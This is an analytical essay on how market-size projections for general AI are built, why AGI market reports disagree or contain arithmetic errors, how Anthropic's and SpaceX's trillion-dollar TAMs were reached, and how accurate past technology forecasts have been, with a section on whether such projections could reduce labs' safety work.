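# Market projections for general AI and their effects on investment and safety

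## What a market projection is and how it could affect safety

A market projection is an estimate of how much money a product or industry will make in a future year. Research firms, consultancies, banks and the companies that hope to earn the money publish these estimates. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Projections for it range from a few billion dollars to more than $30 trillion a year.

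These projections could affect even people who never invest. If large projections attract investment to AI labs, and that investment makes the labs compete harder, the labs may do less safety work, meaning the research, testing, safeguards and delay that reduce the harm a model could do. Any step in this argument could be wrong. The common claim that the projections are inflated also needs checking, since some forecasts about AI have turned out too low.

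### Four kinds of figure

Part of the reason for the enormous spread is that people use the word "market" for four different quantities.

A market-sizing report estimates the current total revenue of a product's sellers and forecasts how fast it will grow. Research firms sell these reports to technology companies, those companies' customers and investors. Gartner, one of the largest such firms, had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025, including revenue from conferences and consulting, according to Daily Research News Online's *Gartner Momentum Slows* (2026). PitchBook, a data service for investors, pools estimates from several research firms and shows their median, according to USC Libraries' *Navigating PitchBook's Market Size Estimates Tool*. Investors can therefore use a figure without reading the assumptions behind it.

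Most reports express growth as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that leads from a starting value to an end value:

CAGR = (end / start)^(1 / years) − 1

*Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019), an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, gives an example from an anonymous former employee of a cheap research firm. Analysts would take a bigger firm's figure of $100 for 2015, raise it to $125 for 2019 and project $180 for 2024. The projection covers five years, so its compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is (180 / 125)^(1/5) − 1, or about 7.6%. According to the former employee, analysts chose whatever rate between 5% and 10% suited them. Starting from the same $125, a 5% rate gives a 2024 market of about $160, and a 10% rate gives about $201. This is one person's account of the low end of the industry, where a report might sell for $1,000 to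 $7,000, and it is little evidence of how the big firms work.

A total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured all of a market. It is a ceiling on revenue, not a sales forecast. The basic calculation multiplies the number of possible customers by the price each would pay in a year. If 10 million programmers could use a coding assistant that costs $240 a year, the TAM is $2.4 billion. If the company then argues that its product can do the programmers' jobs, it can replace the subscription price with their yearly pay. At $60,000 each, the TAM becomes $600 billion, 250 times as much, even though the company has sold no more subscriptions. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki described this reasoning to Fortune for AI that does a piece of work from end to end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish*). It helps explain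 how the AI lab Anthropic could have arrived at the TAM of more than $30 trillion that The Wall Street Journal reported (SpaceX has stated one of $28.5 trillion). In *SpaceX Investors Can't Complain (Correct)*, the columnist Levine (2026) put the upper limit on a TAM at roughly the number of people on Earth times the money they can spend.

Companies produce their own TAMs, often using raw numbers from research firms. Founders first present them in slides to venture capitalists. Later they go in the prospectus, the document (form S-1 in the United States) that a company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The law firm Cooley's model wording for this part of a prospectus, *Market, Industry, and Other Data*, tells investors that industry publications generally do not guarantee the accuracy of their information. According to The Standard's *Anthropic expected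 to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*, a large TAM helps Anthropic support its valuation and heavy spending on infrastructure, decide which products to build, and frame its rivalry with OpenAI and Google.

Estimates of economy-wide value count the gains to everyone who benefits from a technology, most of whom don't sell AI. Economists, banks and consultancies make these estimates, usually for governments and for managers deciding whether to adopt the technology. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, estimated that 63 uses of generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to corporate profits, according to Fast Company's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*. Those profits would go to the firms that use AI, and the estimate doesn't show how much those firms would pay AI companies.

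The last kind of projection is a company's forecast of its own revenue, which it prepares at its own expense to plan spending and raise money. One example is Anthropic's reported ambition of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than one percent of the reported TAM. American companies rarely put such forecasts in the prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, because the law that protects listed firms from lawsuits over honest but mistaken forecasts does not cover IPOs. Many still give forecasts to large investors in presentations called roadshows. In *Finding an Alternative Disclosure Path*, Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues collected the slides from 942 IPO roadshows between 2011 and 2020. They found numerical targets in 37.6% of them and did not find the same targets in the prospectuses. Most of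 the targets were long-run profit margins with no date.

### What "inflated" can mean

Calling a projection inflated may mean that it was higher than what later happened. This is the easiest meaning to test, but only once the outcome is known. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) points out that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known. Among the companies that Alhusaini and colleagues studied, only 13% ever reached the low end of their target for operating profit, so those targets were clearly inflated in this sense.

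Forecasts can also be too low. Norbert Hildebrand, a forecaster of display technology, recalled in Display Daily's *The Art of Technology Forecasts* that early forecasts underestimated both tablets and e-readers, and that nobody at the time foresaw how quickly e-reader sales would fall.

A projection can also be higher than the evidence supported when it was made. Judging this means examining the method and who had an interest in the answer, because a forecast can turn out right or wrong by luck. Hildebrand thinks forecasters lean towards the most optimistic outlook because they sell their reports to companies in the market, few of which would buy a report that gave their product no chance. High numbers also help start-ups find investors. Forecasters seem to suffer little for being wrong, at least over long periods. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes a Gartner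 analyst who read out his old predictions to a conference audience of more than 200. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Ten years after the prediction, most of the audience thought this had still not happened. The analyst joked about his misses, found some truth in each and carried on.

Finally, the figure may measure something other than revenue a seller could collect. Uber's TAM of $6 trillion, which it stated in 2019, counted the value of all the miles that people travel by private car and public transport worldwide. Uber never forecast such sales, but the number can mislead readers who take it for a forecast. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches corporate finance and valuation at New York University, proposed disclosure rules that would make this mistake less likely. In *Triggered Disclosures* (2021), he argued that companies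 that state a TAM should also have to state the size of the existing market and the steps that lead from one to the other. In the accompanying slides, he added that they should have to forecast their own share of the TAM, because otherwise they have little reason to restrain themselves.

Readers can make the same mistake with economy-wide estimates, and it can be costly even when the technology does everything its admirers expect. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total social gain from their innovations after the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Their share started at about 7% and then fell by about 20% a year because of imitators and newer products. Nordhaus applied this to the internet boom, when the value of computing, software and telecommunications companies rose by close to $6 trillion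 from 1995 to 2000. That rise would have made sense if innovators in those industries could have kept 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth. At the historical rate of capture, the same productivity growth justified a rise of about $400 billion. AI companies may keep a larger share than the average innovator did, or a smaller one if cheap open models undercut them.

### From projections to safety work

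The claim that market projections harm safety is a chain with three links:

1. Large projections raise investment in AI.
2. More investment puts the labs under more competitive pressure.
3. Labs under more pressure do less safety work.

The effects multiply, so one weak effect limits the total. If competition leads labs to cut corners but projections hardly influence investors, then more sober projections would do almost nothing for safety, and anyone worried about safety would do better to address the competition directly.

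**Projections and investment.** Pollock and Williams explain why a forecast might help make itself come true. Innovators set their early promises high to attract sponsors, and others join in because they expect the technology to arrive. The standard example is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction of steady growth in the power of microchips. Chipmakers believed it and kept paying for the research that made it come true. But Pollock and Williams do not think every widely shared vision comes true, and the influence they observed most closely was on buyers. An English council that was choosing software asked Gartner about a young supplier, and Gartner's analysts, who had not heard of it, advised against its bid. One of them later met the supplier and was impressed, but the council still dropped it. This case shows that an analyst firm's judgment of one company can sway a purchase, but not that a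 market-size figure can move billions of dollars.

Investors may well discount such figures. Brunicki expects professionals to build their own models of a company's cash flow and to treat a giant TAM as a kind of mission statement, while small investors are more likely to take it at face value. Alhusaini and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts were generally lower than companies' roadshow targets, but that companies with more targets saw larger price changes around the IPO and closer agreement among the analysts covering them. These are correlations, and companies with good prospects may simply give more targets. The IPVM article raises the possibility that executives buy an outside projection to justify a plan they have already made, in which case the investment decision causes the projection.

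The main rival explanation is that investors are responding to real revenue growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. Investors could see the opportunity in growth of more than eightyfold without a research firm's projection. But past revenue alone cannot set a price, so investors also have to forecast. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what a buyer would earn over ten years at the reported valuation of $2 trillion. If revenue is about $82 billion next year and grows rapidly after that, the return is 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9% a year. It is an open question whether published projections change investors' private forecasts. Spending records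 and past booms can help answer it, especially where projections and revenue moved in different directions.

**Investment and competitive pressure.** More capital can fund more rivals and faster training, and it leaves each lab with bills that only large future sales will cover. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. But capital can also relieve pressure, because a lab with as much cash as Anthropic can afford a delay that would ruin a poorer one. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand.

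Labs might compete this hard even without any forecast, for scientific prestige or national advantage, or because each fears what the others will build. Competition may even drive investment, rather than the other way around. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu turned to the stock market to help cover the rising cost of competing, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Economic models can show when a bigger prize should intensify a race, and the telecom and internet booms show what companies did when capital was plentiful.

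**Pressure and safety work.** Testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to release its own model first. Anthropic's legal form reflects this conflict. It is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its opening page that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets the company decide how much weight to give each. Mowshowitz read the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and thought the company would slow the development of the most capable models only if the whole industry did. But a prospectus is a sales document, and a lab may behave better or worse than it tells investors it will.

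Safety work may also be profitable, because businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Competition for these customers could therefore push a lab to test more. This is the rival explanation to test, and it seems most plausible for failures that customers notice and much less plausible for rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. Experiments can vary the pressure on people and measure how often they cut corners. The most direct evidence is the labs' own record of the tests they shortened, the releases they delayed and the safety rules they rewrote, together with what their rivals were doing at the time.

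## What the current figures for general AI measure

Eight research firms estimate the size of the AGI market in 2024, with figures ranging from $0.85 billion to $55.41 billion. Different expectations about technical progress could explain such a spread in forecasts for 2034, but not in figures for a year that is already over. The firms disagree mainly because they define the market differently, and several don't give their definitions.

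### Counting sales of a product without an agreed definition

AGI has no universally accepted definition, as Fortune (2026) pointed out after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. A strict definition may put the 2024 market at zero because nobody sold any AGI that year, while a looser one might include every general-purpose chatbot and coding assistant, and therefore most of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

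The research firms' descriptions fit neither reading. Roots Analysis' *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market* divides AGI into weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence. Weak AI is software for specific tasks, which people usually contrast with AGI, but the report attributes most of the market to it and calls strong AI largely theoretical. Global Insight Services' *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market Analysis and Forecast to 2034* also includes narrow AI, another name for weak AI, among its segments, although it introduces AGI as different from narrow AI. Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial General Intelligence Market Size, Share, Growth and Global Industry Analysis* lists "philosophical AGI" as one of four types but doesn't explain what a customer would be buying.

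Hardware is another source of confusion. The Business Research Company's *Artificial General Intelligence Global Market Report 2026* counts sales of autonomous robots and intelligent sensors. The summary of 360iResearch's *Artificial General Intelligence Market* treats networking equipment, processors and storage as product categories, but the table of contents divides the market into models, platforms, services and tools. A buyer can't tell from this whether the total includes hardware, one of the largest costs in AI. Zion Market Research's press release *Artificial General Intelligence Market Size Set for Explosive Growth* (2025) includes infrastructure and "ethical governance systems", and describes companies as racing to develop consciousness simulators.

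All these descriptions come from the free pages that advertise the reports, which cost several thousand dollars each. The paid versions may define their markets better, but most people will see the totals on the free pages. Three more firms give figures for 2024: Market.us (Mahajan, *Artificial General Intelligence Market*), Market Research Future (Dhapte, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence Market*), and Credence Research (*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market*).

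| Firm | Market in 2024 | Forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune Business Insights | $0.85 billion | $11.0 billion in 2032 | 37.8% (calculated from the two values) |
| Market.us, from Mahajan | $0.99 billion | $32.3 billion in 2034 | 41.7% |
| Roots Analysis | $3.87 billion | $116 billion in 2035 | 36.25% |
| Market Research Future, from Dhapte | $4.49 billion | $50 billion in 2035 | 24.5% |
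| Global Insight Services | $5.6 billion | $183.2 billion in 2034 | 41.7% |
| Credence Research | $6.16 billion | about $63 billion in 2032 (calculated from the growth rate) | 33.65% |
| 360iResearch | $15.17 billion | $169.1 billion in 2032 | 35.17% |
| Zion Market Research | $55.41 billion | $2,016 billion in 2034 | 43.3% |

Market.us and Global Insight Services forecast the same growth rate, so the 5.7-fold gap between their 2034 figures comes entirely from the gap between their 2024 figures. Zion Market Research's forecast for 2034 is 62 times Market.us's, but its starting value is already 56 times as large, so growth accounts for only a factor of 1.1. The three firms therefore disagree mostly about what counts as AGI, rather than how quickly it will spread.

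Pooling the eight firms' estimates does not produce a figure for any single market. A data service that shows the median, as PitchBook does, would report about $5 billion for 2024, a number that none of the firms arrived at.

Two firms can also agree on the size of the market but disagree about who buys the most. Market.us and Fortune Business Insights both put the 2024 market a little under $1 billion, but Mahajan names healthcare as the biggest group of buyers, with 32.2% of sales, while Fortune Business Insights puts banking, finance and insurance first.

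### Checking the arithmetic

A reader who can't see a firm's method can still check whether its numbers agree with each other. The newer listing from Fortune Business Insights gives the market as $1.39 billion in 2026 and $1.85 billion in 2034, and puts growth at 38.2% a year. The two values are eight years apart, so the growth rate they imply is

(1.85 / 1.39)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 3.6% a year.

Growth of 38.2% a year would instead give

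1.39 × 1.382^8 ≈ $18.5 billion.

The listing's figure of $1.85 billion for 2034 probably has a misplaced decimal point and should be $18.5 billion. The publisher's own web page, Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial General Intelligence Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis*, gives the same 38.2% growth rate but no dollar values. The firm's earlier edition put the market at $11.0 billion by 2032, which fits $18.5 billion in 2034 far better than $1.85 billion. However, the listing repeats the smaller figure in its conclusion, where it describes growth from $1.08 billion to $1.85 billion over nine years as rapid expansion.

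In the same listing, the 2026 figures for two regions add up to more than the world total, an error that correcting one decimal point in the forecast wouldn't fix. The listing puts North America at $0.81 billion and India at $0.68 billion, for a sum of $1.49 billion, but gives $1.39 billion for the whole world.

In Zion Market Research's yearly figures, the market grows by between 44.6% and 44.9% in each of the first nine years, then by only 31.0% in 2034. The release gives no reason for the slowdown. It looks as though someone filled in the earlier years using a growth rate slightly above the stated 43.3%, then reduced the last year's growth to match a total already chosen.

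Some mistakes in market reports suggest that the reports were written from a template. In the table of contents of The Business Research Company's AGI report, all five "major trends" concern milk proteins, including rising demand for whey ingredients and ready-to-drink protein beverages. The firm lists AI trends elsewhere on the page, so the mistake doesn't show that the market figure is wrong, but it does suggest that nobody read the contents closely before the report went on sale for $4,490 or more.

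Internal consistency is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Dhapte's figures for five industries and five regions add up exactly to the stated totals in both 2024 and 2035, but anyone can get that result by starting with the total and dividing it. Better evidence would be a forecast that changes when the facts change. 360iResearch's earlier edition has the market growing from $20.13 billion in 2025 to $169.14 billion in 2032. The newer edition, *Artificial General Intelligence Market*, has the same two values.

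### Markets smaller than one of their sellers

Anthropic's revenue was about $16.9 billion in the most recent quarter that Cape Fear Advisors took from the company's prospectus. That is 12 times Fortune Business Insights' estimate of the whole AGI market for all of 2026, and almost twice The Business Research Company's estimate of $9.30 billion for the same year. Both firms list Anthropic among the main companies in the market. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue over two quarters would exceed the $32.3 billion that Market.us forecasts for the entire industry in 2034.

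Either these estimates are far too low, or they leave out most of what Anthropic sells. Leaving it out would be reasonable if the firms defined AGI strictly and thought today's models fell short of it, but then they would need to explain where the revenue they did count came from. Roots Analysis can't make this argument, since most of its market is weak AI. Mahajan cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the world spent more than $154 billion on AI systems in 2023. Roots Analysis' figure of $3.87 billion for 2024 is about 2.5% of that.

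An unclear definition also makes a forecast hard to test, because in 2034 a firm could choose which sales to count as AGI after seeing the results. Whether projections for general AI are inflated, as critics often complain, also depends on the definition. If the market includes the general-purpose models that companies already sell, most of these reports are too low, some by a factor of more than ten. Among the estimates for 2026, only Zion Market Research's, at $116 billion, is well above Anthropic's current annual rate of sales.

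### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

If the companies' own estimates of their total addressable market (TAM) are wrong, they are too high. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, also runs an AI business that includes the chatbot Grok. Its prospectus, filed on 20 May 2026, put its TAM at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest "in human history". *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this figure with the yearly output of the United States. It is about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the TAM, or 93%, by the calculation in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

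SpaceX disclosed seven components and 41 sources for its market data, but not the calculations connecting them. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* tries to reconstruct those calculations.

| Component | SpaceX's figure | Reconstruction by Cape Fear Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | An estimate of the world's entire digital economy |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 126.5 million chips × 7,008 hours a year × $3.33 an hour = $2.95 trillion |
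| Satellite broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households × $42 a month = $882 billion |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people × $11.75 a month = $776 billion |
| Satellite service for mobile phones | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices × $9.50 a month = $741 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending on digital advertising in 2025 |
| Space | $370 billion | Estimates by the space research firm Novaspace |

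The close match for broadband, subscriptions and phones is weak evidence of how SpaceX reached its figures. Cape Fear Advisors had counts of households, people and devices, but it had to choose the monthly prices itself and could have reached almost any total by changing them. The general method is more certain, because SpaceX said it based its broadband and phone estimates on the number of potential customers and assumed revenue from each. By this method, the phone figure requires practically every mobile device outside China and Russia to have a satellite subscription, though SpaceX presents the service as a supplement to ordinary networks.

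Prices matter just as much for AI infrastructure. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, typically rented for $3.33 an hour in 2025. The rent was about $8 in early 2023, according to the data firm that SpaceX cites. Cape Fear Advisors applies the 2025 price to projected demand for data centres in 2030. If the rent falls to $1.75 by then, the same demand would be worth roughly half as much.

Four-fifths of the total addressable market in SpaceX's prospectus is the $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications, the software and AI services that businesses buy. That figure equals an estimate of the global digital economy in a report the prospectus cites, by the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of governments founded in 2020 by Saudi Arabia and several other countries. The estimate counts activity that digital technologies support or make possible, including online shopping, digital banking,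 telecommunications, streaming and online education. By this measure, the digital economy is about a fifth of the $115 trillion the world produces in a year. For comparison, Cape Fear Advisors puts the market for business software in 2030 at $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. It attributes the forecasts to Gartner and IDC but gives no references.

The link to the digital economy is an inference from the matching number. In discussing its AI estimates, SpaceX mentioned projections of demand for data centres, including one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and its own assumptions about chip use and prices. Those would explain the infrastructure figure but not the one nearly ten times as large. If the inference is right, there are two further problems. SpaceX said it left China and Russia out of its global estimates, yet $22.7 trillion is the estimate for the world including both countries.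 The digital economy also already includes telecommunications, data centres and online advertising, so SpaceX counted those markets twice, separately and within the larger figure.

Some double counting remains even if the inference is wrong. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. When a business pays Anthropic for a model, the payment counts toward the applications market. When Anthropic passes part of that money on to SpaceX, that part also counts toward the infrastructure market, so adding the two markets counts it twice. A company that captured both markets would be renting computers to itself, and those sales would cancel out in its accounts.

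The prospectus also gives no target year for the $28.5 trillion. SpaceX wrote in the present tense, although its sources range from prices in 2025 to demand in 2030. Without a target year, no one can test whether the market reached that size on time. SpaceX warned in the risk section that its estimates of market opportunity "may prove to be inaccurate", and elsewhere cautioned readers not to give its market data "undue weight". These warnings are sensible, but they would apply equally to a TAM of $3 trillion or $300 trillion, and an investor can't learn from them which assumption is weakest.

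Damodaran's proposal that companies forecast their share of a total addressable market (TAM) would help here, because investors can estimate the cost of reaching a given share. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX would have to invest $850 billion to $900 billion by 2030 to build up its space business and reach shares of mostly 5% to 10% in its other markets, excluding enterprise applications. The share sale, cash in hand and expected profits would provide $200 billion to $275 billion. The investment estimate uses rough industry ratios of equipment to sales and could be well off. Cape Fear had little information about enterprise applications, because SpaceX had almost no revenue from them and no investment plan specific to them.

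### From wages to revenue

Anthropic's reported TAM of more than $30 trillion starts from the work AI could do. Pay accounts for roughly half of world output, so $30 trillion is about half of everything that the world's workers earn. The figure may be a fair measure of how much work a sufficiently capable AI could affect. To get from there to the revenue of companies that sell AI takes at least three more numbers:

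revenue = wages × share of the work AI does × share of employers who use it × price as a fraction of the wages it replaces

The 10 million programmers on $60,000 a year earn $600 billion in total. If AI can do half of their work, half of their employers use it, and it costs a tenth of the wages it replaces, the revenue is $600 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or $15 billion. These fractions are invented, but they show how far revenue can fall below the wage total even if the technology works. The $15 billion is still more than six times the $2.4 billion from subscriptions at $240 a year. The same fractions would turn $30 trillion of wages into $750 billion of revenue. Raising them to 80%, 80% and 30% gives $5.8 trillion.

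Partial automation limits the first fraction. A job consists of many tasks, and an employer who automates half of them may still need the person for the rest. A programmer whose AI assistant writes the code still has to find out what the customer wants and take responsibility for the result. If the employer keeps the programmer at full pay and gets more software, it saves no wages to spend on the AI and has to pay for it out of what the additional software earns.

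A single seller of AI programmers could charge almost as much as a human programmer costs, but competition between several sellers tends to push the price down towards the cost of running the model. A salary of $60,000 is about $29 an hour for full-time work. If one H100 could do a programmer's work at a programmer's speed, which is a great simplification, the computing would cost $3.33 an hour, or about 12% of the wage. The employer would keep most of the saving at first. If the employer also has competitors, its customers would eventually get much of the saving through lower prices.

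Human wages are also a poor guide to the value of work that machines can do cheaply. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and does one sum every ten seconds is paid about 5.6 cents a sum. At that rate, a laptop that does a billion sums a second would produce about $1,750 trillion worth of arithmetic in a year, 15 times the output of the world economy. Laptops sell for far less because the price of arithmetic collapsed when machines took it over. People now use vastly more arithmetic, and they get most of the benefit, rather than the computer makers.

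AI companies might keep prices higher than this suggests. A lab with the only model good enough for some valuable task can charge a high price for it, and businesses may stay with a supplier they trust. But a revenue forecast would have to show how long such advantages last, which can't be inferred from the wage bill.

### Economy-wide value as a check

McKinsey's estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year is based on the benefit to users. A business won't knowingly keep paying more for a tool than the tool earns it, so if the estimate doesn't subtract the cost of the AI, it is also an upper limit on what businesses would pay for the 63 uses it covers. SpaceX's figure for enterprise applications is five to nine times as large.

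General AI could have many uses beyond McKinsey's 63, which would raise the limit on its revenue. But if AI companies kept the 7% that Nordhaus found innovators keep at first, they would earn only about $180 billion to $310 billion a year on McKinsey's figures. The comparison is rough, since Nordhaus measured the gain to the whole of society, while McKinsey looked only at profits. Even so, McKinsey's economy-wide estimate could support revenue of $20 trillion or $30 trillion only if it were much larger and AI companies kept all of the value.

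### The case for a very large number

Defenders of large TAMs can point out that a TAM is an upper limit, so it is supposed to be high. Investors use it to judge whether a company will run out of customers, and an error of several trillion dollars may not change that judgment. Lichtenberg expected analysts to question SpaceX's figure but found it hard to dismiss the argument that the company competes in every major technology market of the coming century.

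A better argument for starting from wages is that starting from software sales has worked badly. Research firms that treated AGI as a new category of software, with a few early buyers in banking and healthcare, produced market estimates that a single lab's revenue exceeded almost at once. If general AI is by definition able to do most intellectual work, the pay for that work is a more natural starting point than last year's software sales, and using it would at least have led an analyst in 2024 to consider the right customers.

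Cheaper work could also create new demand. Few small businesses can afford a lawyer to read every contract, and few families can afford a private tutor for every subject, so today's wage bill leaves out most of their potential demand for these services. If the price of a service falls by 90% and people buy more than ten times as much, total spending on it rises. But this has to happen in a great many services to make up for falling prices in all of them.

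These arguments justify using a broad category, but not treating all the money in it as possible revenue, and they don't help an investor choose between $750 billion and $5.8 trillion. Damodaran's alternative is $3 trillion to $4 trillion. AI companies would have to collect 10% to 13% of the $30 trillion in wages to reach that, which is demanding but doesn't require every job to disappear or every customer to pay a human wage. His range is also well above the research firms' highest forecast, Zion Market Research's $2 trillion. Even $3 trillion would be about 44 times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at an annual rate, so an investor could reject the $30 trillion figure and still expect AI sales to grow enormously.

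## How accurate market-size forecasts have been

Most forecasts of the AGI market are for the 2030s, so nobody can check them yet. But the target dates of many older forecasts of new markets have passed, and a few researchers have studied how accurate those forecasts were. The simplest score for a numerical forecast is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast divided by the outcome. If a company forecasts sales of $300 million and actual sales are $100 million, the ratio is 3. If it had forecast $50 million, the ratio would be 0.5.

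Forecasts of what a technology will do can differ greatly in accuracy from forecasts of the money it will make. A 1969 study for the American telephone company AT&T forecast that 3 million picture telephones would be in use in the United States by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion. Video calls became common decades later, mostly as a free feature of phones and computers that people had bought for other reasons.

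### Whether the technology arrived

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight reviewers judge all 100 forecasts. They rated fewer than half as good and timely, meaning that the innovation had appeared before the century ended. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

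Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has looked into the record of long-range forecasting, considered Albright's method reasonable. But this is a single list by two authors, and the reviewers had to interpret loosely worded items themselves.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a broader collection of forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though Fye and colleagues found nothing in their data to explain why. When a predicted date was wrong, it was as likely to be too late as too early. If technology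 forecasters were all too optimistic, most of the wrong dates should have been too early.

These results give some reason to take forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, since AI is a computing technology, but they are less encouraging about revenue. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that under half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise helped only weakly, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Revenue is an effect of a technology, and it depends on prices, rivals and customers' habits as well as on whether the technology works. Engineers have no special knowledge of the first three.

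### Whether the money followed

In *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College, and his co-author Conrad Berenson reviewed about 90 forecasts of growth markets from the American business press of 1960 to 1979. They judged roughly half of the forecasts failures.

His book *Megamistakes* (1989) reports a much worse record. Only about 20% of the forecasts it covers proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, while *Back to the future again* gives his estimate as less than a quarter of predicted growth markets. Its sources may explain part of the difference. Schnaars drew on dozens of studies, including Kahn and Wiener's list and a 1966 exercise by the engineering company TRW, as well as magazines and corporate reports. TRW had asked 27 leading scientists which products offered the greatest opportunities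 for business growth. Their answers included a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MEGAMISTAKES* (1989). Because the book's success rate includes predictions of this kind, it is a poor guide to how far wrong a forecast of software sales is likely to be.

In 1972, moving sidewalks were forecast to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. In 1984, forecasters expected sales of computerphones, desk telephones with a computer built in, to reach $1 billion a year within a few years, but the market never appeared. Overestimating growth by a few percentage points can't explain errors this large. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that customers wanted the products at their prices.

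Some markets grew much later than forecast. In 1968, when businesses were using only about 4,000 fax machines to send letters, one executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and took most of an hour to send a page. Sales took off only after the price fell and the speed improved, and they were still just under 300,000 in 1987. The forecast might count as roughly right in hindsight, but a company that had built a factory because of it would have gone nearly 20 years without the expected customers.

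Schnaars wrote that computers were the only industry in which such dazzling predictions had consistently come true. Prices kept falling and performance kept improving, and each improvement opened a larger market. He thought fast change in one direction was easier to forecast than slow change that kept shifting direction. An optimist about AI revenue can reasonably argue that AI is a similar exception.

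Companies do better when they forecast sales of a product they are about to launch. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) reviewed the research and cited a 1967 survey by Donald Tull, in which the median error was 26% and the median bias was about 22% towards optimism. The companies knew what they were selling and roughly what it would cost, which nobody yet knows about general AI in 2034.

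More complex models didn't necessarily forecast better. Armstrong and colleagues described a test of six diffusion models, which assume that a product spreads through a population along a curve, as an infection does. The test compared their forecasts for sales of dishwashers, air conditioners, clothes dryers and colour televisions with a straight line drawn through past sales. Over the next one to three years, the straight line was off by 18.5% on average, and the diffusion models by 43% to 81%. All the forecasts started from 1961, which may have been an unlucky year for the models, but the result is a reason for caution about the smooth growth curves in reports on the AGI market, which extend eight to eleven years ahead.

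According to Research Rockstar, a blog by a market research practitioner, research firms forecast markets with little history by combining suppliers' own expectations, an estimate of the total available market and a hunch about the growth rate. For personal computers, an analyst can ask each manufacturer how many it expects to ship. Mature markets are easier to forecast because last year's sales are known and next year's will probably be similar. In a new market, most suppliers are start-ups that need investors, so using their sales expectations brings their optimism into the forecast.

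### Which forecasts anyone can score

Any success rate depends on which forecasts people can still find. Research firms sell the latest edition of a report, and the old one usually disappears or stays behind a paywall. Often only a press release remains, with the headline number but not the definition of the market. Even researchers with a budget lose many cases. In a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues, the analytics company Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from old documents and validated 435 of them. If vague forecasts drop out more often than precise ones, the accuracy rate describes the more precise forecasts rather than the industry as a whole.

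People also remember forecasts selectively, usually the failures. They still tell stories about picture telephones and the Edsel, the 1950s car that Ford expected to be a great success, and the internet-traffic forecasts of the late 1990s are famous because they were so wrong. Few people mention the successful forecasts for video recorders, microwave ovens and express mail, which Schnaars acknowledged.

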